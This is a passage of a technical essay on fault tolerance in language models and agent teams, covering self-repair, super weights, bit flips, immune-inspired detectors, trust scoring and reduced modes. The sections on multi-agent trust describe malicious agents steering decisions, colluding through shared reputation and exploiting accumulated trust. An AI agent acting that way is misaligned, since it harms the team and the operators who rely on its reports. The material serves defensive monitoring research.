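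This approach depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 100 moves, two calls would often disagree on at least one move, and the run would cost about 2.7 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' formula. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much, because a call would almost never get every move right. Von Neumann restored his signals after every operation for a similar reason.

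The software also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, but answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average accuracy. The larger benefit was fewer shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. They were both wrong much more often when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair bad formatting.

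### Where more votes make things worse

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it, and a short conventional program could have done the same. Every step had exactly one right answer under that strategy, so the software could compare votes character by character. In most office work, two good answers will differ in wording and split the vote unless the system can recognise that they mean the same thing. An agent also has to vote before it acts, because a later vote can't undo an action such as paying a refund. In a preliminary experiment, agents broke multiplication problems into steps themselves and voted on both the steps and the answers. They solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones, but multiplication answers are also easy to compare.

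The formula's most important assumption is that votes on the same step are independent and more likely to be right than wrong. A high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If the model is right only 40% of the time on one step, the right answer wins there 23% of the time with k = 3, which limits the chance of a perfect run to 23%, however reliable the other million steps are. Raising k to 10 lowers that limit to less than 2%, because extra votes make the more likely answer win more often, and on this step that answer is wrong.

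Meyerson and colleagues' run contained a mild case at step 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the wrong answers they published, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top one, so it moved disk 13 onto that peg. The model recorded the resulting positions in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make such errors less alike.

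Checking the move against the puzzle's rules would have worked better here than voting. The top disk on that peg was really disk 2, so the move was illegal, and a few lines of code would have rejected it.

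## Measuring what damage does to a trained model

Researchers have long said that neural networks degrade gracefully, by analogy with brains. A network spreads what it has learned over many weights, so losing a few should make it only slightly worse. Experiments on language models partly support this. Most random damage does little harm, and when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often partly compensate. But setting two particular weights to zero, out of more than a billion, stops some models from producing sensible text.

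### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns that total into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit makes a token more probable. Attention layers contain heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Feed-forward layers then process the information at each position separately.

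Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much one head contributes directly to the correct token's logit, which is called the head's direct effect. To find its total effect, they disable the head, run the model again and measure how much the logit changes. The total effect includes whatever later layers do differently because the head is missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If the logit falls by only 0.2 when they disable the head, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3:

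self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the total and direct effects of disabling a layer in a model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because disabling a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. When they disabled a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the leading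 token's logit and now reduced it less.

Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the disabled head, so the model did better without that head.

They also found that part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually shrinks the total to a new size, S′, so the division enlarges everything that is left:

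change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% difference in scale offsets 0.19 of the loss without any later layer responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

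### Why later layers compensate

An early explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that each layer improves on a running guess. If an early attention head fails to do a job, the signs that it needs doing still reach later layers, and a head there may do it.

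Another, simpler possibility is that a later part always cancels a fixed share of what an earlier part adds. Suppose the earlier part adds 1 to a logit and the later part subtracts 70% of that, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the earlier part then lowers the logit by only 0.3, although its direct effect was 1, because the later part's subtraction also disappears.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair mostly is. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then weakened, cancelled or reversed that signal in steps. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later parts they tested changed roughly linearly with the signal, 52 in the opposite direction and 16 in the same direction. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also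 predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. A backup that switches on after a failure would instead do little until the signal fell below some level, and then start contributing. If this account is right, self-repair isn't homeostasis, since nothing in the network compares the output with a value it should have.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the compensating parts as dormant backups. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute most to predicting "Mary". Disabling all three reduced Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Disabling them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find backups, they measure how much more each head matters once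 the main heads are disabled. By this measure, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task and found that seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed the straight-line pattern, all of them opposing the signal. The two groups disagree about what the backups do before any damage. But both groups' results indicate that disabling parts one at a time can make a model look sturdier than it is, which matters more for reliability testing than their disagreement.

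Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sentence to test six models trained on identical data in the same order. They disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the leading name. Before any damage, these heads took away 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so easing that suppression could restore more in the smallest model.

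Backup heads still helped the largest model. In a test with slightly more damage, it lost 0.58 logits normally and 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues prevented those heads from responding. When they damaged the heads by quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory), 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. These results come from one narrow task, but they are a good reason not to assume that a large model will tolerate the same compression as a smaller one that has been tested.

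### Super weights

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few weights to zero in ten models. An earlier study had located these "super weights" in five of the models by looking for spikes in the values passing through the network. Those five models all collapsed. The results below show how four of them scored on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

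| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to compute | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to compute | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in OLMo-7B. Since these models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, both were predicting text about as badly as random guessing. Yet OLMo-7B still answered most of the science questions correctly, because it only had to rank the four answers it was given. Its score fell by 13 points, so an engineer who ran only that test would not have seen that the model could no longer predict text.

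In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues chose the largest weights in the network instead, and setting two of them to zero had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the evidence is weak because they selected the weights differently in the two groups of models. Llama-3-8B collapsed while Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, was unharmed, which suggests that choosing weights by size missed the critical ones. Looking for spikes in the second group would show whether those models also have super weights.

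Removing many unimportant weights can do less harm than removing a single important one. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could remove the smallest 30 to 50% of a network's weights without retraining it. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, so even for the smallest weights, the loss was not proportional to the number removed.

### Random hardware errors

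Computers store numbers as bits, and a stray particle or a change in voltage can flip one. Engineers call this a soft error because it corrupts a value without breaking the hardware. The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, five for its scale and ten for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, while flipping the top scale bit changes it to 32,768.

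Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three models with 4 to 9 billion weights on thirteen tasks. In each trial they flipped one bit in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. They made the flip while the model was reading the prompt, producing the first token of its answer, or producing a later token. They ran ten trials for every question. The table gives average scores, in percent, for flips in intermediate results.

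| Task | No fault | Reading the prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.97 | 60.47 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |

In all three tasks, faults did the most harm while the model was generating its first token, partly because of how the tests work. In a yes-or-no question the first token is the answer, so later faults can't change the score. In the mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, a fault during a later token did almost as much harm as one while it processed the prompt. In the programming task, some late faults may have occurred after the program was finished.

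The location of the fault also mattered. In one model with 32 blocks, each a pair of attention and feed-forward layers, accuracy on science questions stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% when the fault was in any of the first 29 blocks, but fell to about 80.3% when it was in the last three. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction, since an early error passes through many later layers that can dilute it. A flipped weight also did less harm in a model divided into experts, because most experts were inactive at any moment.

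The average loss was no more than about 5 points on any task, but the damage depended heavily on which bit was flipped. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top scale bit in one model during the prompt, its score on the yes-or-no questions fell from 84.00% to 62.79%. At every other position they tested, the score stayed above 80%. A 21-point drop at one position in sixteen averages out to 1.3 points, almost exactly the loss they measured when they flipped bits at random, so that single bit may account for nearly all the harm.

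Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found a similar pattern in OPT-125M, a small model. In each of 500 trials, they flipped a different random set of roughly 200,000 bits in its main weights, or about 3 in every 10,000. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but it passed 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. When they examined some of these collapses, they found single flips that could each cause a collapse alone. The weights involved all multiplied the same input, whose value reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in one of those weights could therefore have at least 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight that multiplied a neighbouring input.

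Both studies altered numbers inside the model, but a fault in a graphics processor can also corrupt an instruction that calculates where in memory to read or write. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected instruction-level faults into six models with up to 3.2 billion weights, running each model 4,000 times. One fault caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault had acted independently, eight would have done so in 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs. The measured rate is close to this, so the faults don't seem to have made one another much worse.

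As the number of faults rose, crashes increased much faster than silent errors. A crash is not graceful degradation, but unlike a silent error, it alerts the operator that something has gone wrong.

Chai and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that early layers correct themselves. In one model, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30%. Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as an error, whereas Huang and colleagues counted only wrong answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

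### Designing a damage test

Engineers can damage the same model thousands of times and restore it exactly after each trial. A useful test varies the amount of damage, its place and its timing, because each of these changed the results above. It should also include combinations, such as a group of heads together with their backups. (Faults in the tools an agent uses need tests of their own.)

Random testing requires many trials to catch rare failures. If 5.2% of trials end in collapse, as in Liu and Chen's experiment, the chance of seeing no collapse is 59% with ten trials and 4% with sixty. Even thousands of trials are unlikely to hit two particular weights among a billion, so engineers also need to search for weak points, for example by looking for the spikes that reveal super weights. Engineers should then report the worst result and the share of trials below an acceptable level, along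 with the average.

The way a model is damaged can distort the result. Rushing and Nanda warn that replacing a head's output with zeros may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Replacing it with the head's output on another text is usually safer. The undamaged model must also be good at the task. Huang and colleagues found that faults made little difference on some multilingual questions because the models were already close to guessing.

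None of these studies tested whether the most important functions fail last, which graceful degradation also requires. OLMo-7B could still choose among answers after it had lost the ability to predict ordinary text, but nobody had designed it to protect one ability over the other. To test this, an engineer would need to rank the functions by importance and then measure each one as the damage increased.

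### What brains can relearn

The analogy with brains comes partly from the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who removed parts of rats' cortex in the 1920s. The more he removed, the worse the rats did in mazes, but the location made little difference. This may be because a rat can use several senses to find its way through a maze. In people, a small stroke in the left frontal lobe can take away most speech, while a larger one elsewhere may have milder effects. So brains, like language models, tolerate much scattered damage but not the loss of certain small parts.

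Compensation can also hide damage in both brains and trained models. People with Parkinson's disease usually start having trouble moving only after they have lost a large share of the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, ten attention heads lost 1.70 logits of support for the right answer, but support for that answer in the model's output fell by only 0.54.

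Single errors affect brains and models differently, because a neuron has a maximum firing rate. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 multiplies it by 65,536, but no fault can strengthen a neuron's signal that much. Engineers can set a similar limit in software by restricting values to the range seen in normal use.

Brains and language models differ most in what happens after the damage. Many people who have had a stroke regain some speech or movement over weeks and months, partly because practice changes the connections in surviving areas of the brain. A language model in service normally has fixed weights, so its self-repair happens within a single computation and doesn't improve with use.

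A network can learn to tolerate errors if someone trains it further. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested this with corrupted inputs instead of damaged weights. A small network trained to continue number sequences still got half its answers right when Garg and Beck corrupted 40% of the numbers. After further training on corrupted sequences, it did so with 90% corrupted, with no measurable loss on clean sequences. Garg and Beck had to supply the examples and the right answers for this training. A deployed model with a flipped weight gets no such training, and the weight stays wrong until someone repairs it or reloads a clean copy.

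## Detecting faults with methods taken from the immune system

A flipped weight or a misled agent may show up only as slightly odd output, and engineers can't list every form of odd output in advance. The immune system similarly has to recognise viruses and bacteria that the body has never met. Computer scientists have borrowed two of its methods. One generates detectors at random and filters them, and the other checks for signs of damage and treats whatever was active at the time as a possible cause.

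### Negative selection

T cells are white blood cells with receptors that bind to foreign proteins. The body makes these receptors by a partly random process, so some of them bind to its own proteins. Young T cells mature in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, where those that react to the body's own proteins die. Immunologists call this negative selection. Anything the surviving cells bind to is probably foreign.

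*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) used the same procedure to detect changes in computer files. The program cuts a file into strings of equal length and generates random strings of that length. It discards any random string that matches a piece of the file and keeps the rest as detectors. From then on it compares the file with the detectors, and any match means the file has changed.

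In their example, the file consists of eight strings of four bits:

0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

The program generates 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001, which occur in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus then changes the last string from 0011 to 0111, the first detector matches it. The program would miss a change to 0110, because neither detector matches that string.

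Long strings almost never match exactly, so Forrest and colleagues counted two strings as matching if they agreed in enough consecutive positions. With 32-bit strings and a run of eight, two random strings match with a probability P of about 5%. The chance that N detectors all miss a randomly changed string is

P(miss) = (1 − P)ᴺ

Forty-six detectors should therefore miss about 9% of such changes, however large the file is. The expensive part is making the detectors. A random string survives only if it matches nothing in the file, so the program has to generate about

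N / (1 − P)ˢ

random strings to protect a file of s strings. For 8 strings, 69 attempts gave 46 detectors. For 128 strings, which is only 512 bytes, it took about 35,000, and the detectors caught 84% of changes instead of the predicted 91%. Requiring a longer run makes detectors easier to produce, but each one then recognises fewer changes.

With ten detectors, the method caught a real virus in all 100 trials. The virus added 300 bytes to a program file, and such a large change gave the detectors many chances to match. Forrest and colleagues also proposed giving each computer its own random set of detectors, so that if one computer missed a virus, another would probably detect it.

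They warned that the method suits data that rarely change. Program files rarely change, but an agent's normal behaviour changes with each new kind of task, and any new behaviour may match an existing detector.

### Too much space to cover

Kim and Bentley later tested negative selection on real network traffic in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* and found a severe scaling problem. They suggested using negative selection only to remove faulty detectors, and producing good ones by other means.

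Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, tested a version for numerical measurements. Each observation is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. Each detector is a ball placed away from the normal points, and a new point inside any ball raises an alarm. The method worked well for iris flowers described by four measurements. After training on half the flowers of one species, the program correctly classified 99.97% of the flowers from other species as foreign and misclassified 1.3% of the flowers from the training species.

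The same method detected less than 3% of attacks in records of network connections, which had 41 measurements each. A one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that learns a boundary around normal examples, detected 99.8% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

Geometry explains much of the failure. The largest circle that fits in a square fills 79% of it, and the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 52%. In 10 dimensions the ball fills 0.25%, and in 41 it fills less than a billionth of a trillionth. Balls that fit inside the space therefore cover almost none of it, while much larger balls lie mostly outside it. Stibor's program stopped after an average of 1.4 balls because it wrongly estimated that it had covered 99% of the space.

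Describing the small region where normal data lie is easier than trying to cover all the space around it. When Stibor stored the normal examples and flagged any point far from all of them, the program caught nearly every attack. It also raised no false alarms, but that proves little because he tested it on the same normal examples it had stored.

Negative selection was also supposed to need only normal examples, which would help in detecting faults that nobody has seen yet. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the version with balls also needed abnormal examples to be accurate, while the support vector machine did not. That leaves little reason to prefer negative selection to ordinary anomaly detection. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*,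 concluded that engineers had copied the immune principle too naively. The body has hundreds of billions of T cells and keeps replacing them, so it can search far more wastefully than a computer can.

### Danger signals and dendritic cells

According to danger theory, the immune system responds to signs of damage more than to foreignness, since many foreign things, such as food, are harmless. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomoly Detection* (2010) describes two kinds of signal. Cells that die chaotically, as in an injury, release danger signals, while cells that die in the body's regulated way release safe signals. Dendritic cells collect both, along with fragments of nearby material, and then stimulate or restrain T cells.

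Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, give a simple version for computers. Its inputs are a danger signal D, a safe signal S and a stream of suspects, such as the identity numbers of running programs. The software deals the suspects out in turn to 100 artificial cells, each with a limited lifespan. Whenever new signals arrive, every cell loses D + S from its lifespan and adds

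k = D − 2S

to a running total. When its lifespan runs out, the cell reports its total and its suspects, and starts again. A positive total means that the cell collected those suspects in dangerous conditions. A suspect's score is the share of its appearances that come from cells with positive totals.

If D is 30 and S is 5, each reading uses up 35 units of lifespan and adds 20 to the total. A cell with a lifespan of 100 reports after three readings, with a total of 60, while a cell with a lifespan of 30 reports after one. Short-lived cells therefore pick up brief events, and long-lived cells average over several readings.

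Greensmith and Aickelin tested this on a recorded session in which someone scanned a network for ways in. The danger signal was the rate of outgoing data packets, and the safe signal was high when that rate was steady. The scanning program scored 0.97 and the process that launched it 0.83, both above the alarm threshold of 0.69. The command shell used in the session and another program, both of which they classed as normal, scored 0.62 and 0.20. The algorithm never examines what a program does, so a harmless program that is busy during an attack also scores higher.

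Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a set of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. In the version above, k is positive whenever D is more than twice S, so the boundary is a straight line on a graph of D against S. Suppose an agent normally makes ten searches an hour, and both none and a hundred indicate a fault. No single cut-off on the count separates normal from faulty, so an engineer would first have to convert the count into a danger signal that rises as the count moves away from ten in either direction, and that conversion is most of the work of detecting the fault.

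### A danger score for teams of agents

Darabi, Naik and colleagues apply the idea to teams of language-model agents in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. In their Bio-Autonomic Framework, each agent watches the others, judges how dangerous they seem, and plans its actions accordingly.

A trained program converts each interaction, including the colleague's text, its use of tools and its delays, into three numbers. The safe signal measures normal behaviour. The danger signal measures unexpected trouble, such as nonsensical output. The third signal measures resemblance to known threats, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The agent adds up each signal over successive interactions until the three totals together pass a threshold. It then computes a score:

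k = (w_D C_D + w_P C_P − w_S C_S) / (w_D C_D + w_P C_P + w_S C_S)

Here C_D, C_P and C_S are the totals for danger, known threats and safety, and the w's are their weights. If all the weights are 1 and the totals are 4, 3 and 2, the score is (4 + 3 − 2)/9 = 0.56. A score of 1 means all the evidence points to danger, and −1 means it all points to safety. The totals then return to zero.

Darabi and colleagues' formula has less in common with dendritic cells than its name, the "mature context antigen value", suggests. Greensmith and Aickelin use the same name for the share of a suspect's appearances that occur in dangerous conditions, which depends on a population of cells with different lifespans. Darabi and colleagues' formula has no such population, only one set of totals for each pair of agents. Its value is positive exactly when the weighted danger and threat totals exceed the weighted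 safe total, so it is another linear rule. Any subtler judgement has to come from the program that produces the signals.

The agent combines this score with its trust in the colleague, T, which lies between 0 and 1. When it compares possible actions, it subtracts a penalty from their expected value:

penalty = λ × max(0, k) × (1 − T)

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty has to apply only to actions that rely on that colleague. If the agent subtracted it from every action, its choice wouldn't change.

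### Trust without an expiry date

Trust comes from two running counts, α for good evidence and β for bad:

α ← α + σ(−ck)

β ← β + σ(ck)

T = α / (α + β)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and c sets how sharply the counts respond to the score. Each reading adds a total of 1 to the two counts. If c is 5, a score of 0.56 adds 0.94 to β and 0.06 to α, and a score of −0.56 does the reverse.

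Suppose both counts start at 1, and a colleague gives 100 readings of −0.56, then develops a fault and starts giving 0.56.

| Bad readings after 100 good ones | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Because old evidence never expires, it takes 100 bad readings to cancel 100 equally good ones. An agent's good record also shrinks the penalty for a bad reading. At a trust of 0.93, the penalty for the first bad reading is about a seventh of what it would be at 0.50. An agent that works well for months and is then taken over by an attacker would therefore keep much of its influence for a long time.

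Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that evidence accumulates indefinitely and propose gradually discounting older evidence. If the counts of good and bad evidence both shrank by 5% before each new reading, trust in the same agent would fall to a half after about 14 bad readings. But a bad agent could then regain trust just as quickly by behaving well. One remedy would be to discount good evidence faster than bad, much as the immune system keeps memory cells for infections it has already fought.

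Agents also share trust scores through a gossip protocol, in which each agent periodically picks another at random and averages its scores with that agent's. If one gives a third agent a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, an equal average is 0.5. Warnings can spread this way without a central authority, but so can false ratings, because the averaging formula gives a distrusted agent's scores the same weight as any other's. A malicious agent could therefore vouch for an accomplice. Darabi and colleagues leave coordinated deception to future work. Their formula for choosing actions uses only direct trust, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to decide where to include shared reputation.

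### What improved the results

Darabi and colleagues tested the framework with two fault-injection methods from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). One corrupts an agent's messages at random, and the other replaces an agent with a malicious or clumsy one. When they corrupted messages with a probability of 20%, teams of GPT-4o agents using the framework lost 4.8% of their performance and recovered 93% of that loss. The best of four rival systems lost 21.6% and recovered 19% of that. The rivals were not designed to handle faulty agents, so the comparison favors the framework.

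Some of the gains are too large for fault detection to explain easily. In a cooking game that requires teamwork, an ordinary team using the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at the easiest level 4% of the time with no injected faults. With the framework, the success rate was 72%. Isolating a bad agent should at best restore a team's normal performance. Either the framework was also catching the small model's everyday mistakes, or another part of it made the team better at the game.

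Darabi and colleagues ran an ablation that tested some of the parts separately. They put one malicious agent in a team of GPT-4o agents and varied how the others tracked trust.

| Trust mechanism | Faulty agent identified | Faulty agent steered the group's decision |
|---|---|---|
| No trust ledger | 18% | 65.4% |
| Direct trust only | 73% | 15.2% |
| Direct trust and shared reputations | 94% | 1.5% |

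This is good evidence that keeping a record of colleagues' behaviour helps, and that sharing it helps further. Only the trust mechanism varied, so the results don't show what the immune-inspired score adds. Researchers could test that by keeping the shared trust record and replacing the score with an ordinary anomaly detector.

Such detectors already exist for teams of language-model agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) checks low-level system measurements and the agents' text for anomalies. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates how a message would spread through a team and compares the result with patterns learned from harmless traffic. It does this before the agents act on the message, because detecting a bad agent from its output may come too late to prevent irreversible damage.

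### False alarms and autoimmunity

The ablation also doesn't report how often the agents wrongly identified another agent as faulty. The immune system can make the same mistake. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes autoimmunity as the immune system confusing the body's own cells with infectious ones, which can kill the host.

When faults are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are faulty, d the share of faulty actions that the detector catches, and f the share of normal actions that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is

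P(fault, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are faulty and 99,900 are normal. The detector flags 95 of the faulty actions and 999 of the normal ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false-alarm rate.

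| Detector | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.4% false alarms | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Two independent checks, each with 1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 90% |

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software "thymus" that tests each new defence on harmless actions and rejects it if it blocks too many. The paper calls the share of harmless actions blocked the autoimmunity rate and suggests a limit of 1 to 5%. The design is conceptual, with no experiments. The table suggests that this limit is far too loose for rare faults. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless steps would set off 10 to 50 false alarms. If each one stopped the agent, it would almost never finish a long task.

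A second check is the most effective remedy in the table, and the body uses one too. Stibor explains that a B cell, which makes antibodies, must both recognise something foreign and receive a signal from a helper T cell that recognises the same thing before it can start a response. In *LumiMAS*, a second program that classifies each anomaly cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. That would reduce a 1% rate to 0.4%, provided the second program dismissed no real faults. The second program did misclassify some deliberate manipulation as ordinary hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. The 90% in the table also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but the mistakes of two language models are often correlated.

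Repeated observations can help in the same way, which is a good reason to keep a trust ledger. If 1 agent in 1,000 is persistently faulty, and the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate apply to each action, three alarms in a row make it 99.9% likely that the agent is faulty. This again assumes that errors are independent, but an honest agent with an unusual job may set off the same false alarm every time.

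A fault detector that learns from its own alarms can start to treat more and more healthy behaviour as faulty, much as an autoimmune disease attacks healthy tissue. O'Keeffe built an immune-inspired detector for simulated robots that wear out gradually. It keeps short recordings of each robot's behaviour and treats a pattern as suspicious if one robot keeps repeating it while the others do not. In tests with ten robots, one of them developing a fault, the detector wrongly flagged the healthy robots for a median of 0% of the time. O'Keeffe then let the detector learn from the faults it had found, in two rounds, which helped it catch motor faults earlier. For sensor faults, however, each round added milder patterns to its list of faults, and after the second round it had a high rate of false alarms in swarms of every size.

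The Bio-Autonomic Framework could fall into a similar loop. Its agents train their shared signal program on examples they label themselves. They label an interaction as anomalous if it came before a poor result or caused a sharp fall in trust. A false accusation that sharply lowers trust can therefore become a training example, which makes further false accusations more likely. Engineers could guard against this by having people check a sample of the labels.

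Comparing a robot with its peers is also less reliable when most of them are faulty. In O'Keeffe's tests, false alarms for motor faults increased once six or more of the ten robots were wearing out at the same time, especially in the versions that had learned from earlier detections. A team of agents that all run on the same language model could instead miss faults, because a mistake they all make wouldn't stand out when they are compared.

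## Designing reduced modes of operation

Detecting a fault helps only if the system can respond usefully. When nobody can fix the fault at once, the best response is usually to switch to a reduced mode. To design one, engineers rank the system's functions by importance, define a mode for each kind of loss, and set the conditions for entering and leaving it. They also decide what to tell users, and they rehearse the switch.

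The owners of the shop whose agent handles refunds might rank avoiding wrong payments first, letting customers reach a person second, reporting on orders third and giving product advice last. They could then plan as follows.

| What is lost | Reduced mode | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model | A smaller model reports on orders, and refunds wait | Three requests in a row time out | The main model passes test requests for ten minutes |
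| The order database | The agent answers general questions only | A lookup fails, or the data are over an hour old | Fifty lookups in a row match the shop's records |
| Confidence in refund decisions | The agent drafts refunds and staff approve them | Refunds reach twice the daily average | Staff find the cause, then approve 200 drafts without a correction |
| Staff to approve refunds | The agent takes details and promises a reply next day | The queue passes 30 minutes | The queue falls below 10 minutes |

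Each row is based on what has been lost, whatever the cause. A power cut, a bad update and an unpaid bill can all make the main model unavailable, and the same reduced mode handles all three. This keeps the number of modes small, which matters because losses can coincide. Four kinds of loss give 16 combinations, including the one with no loss, and somebody has to check that the modes don't conflict.

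Leaving a reduced mode should be harder than entering it. If one failed request switched the shop to the smaller model and one success switched it back, a main model that failed half the time would keep the service flipping between the two. A gap between the conditions for entering and leaving the mode prevents this, like the gap between the heating and cooling temperatures in the incubator.

Customers need to know what has changed and what to do about it. "I can't see your order at the moment, but I can pass a message to staff" is more useful than an apology for technical difficulties. Operators need a notice too, because a backup that works well can hide the loss of the main system for weeks. Rehearsing the switch to the backup on a quiet day shows whether its password has expired and whether staff still remember how to approve a refund.

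### Outages and wrong answers

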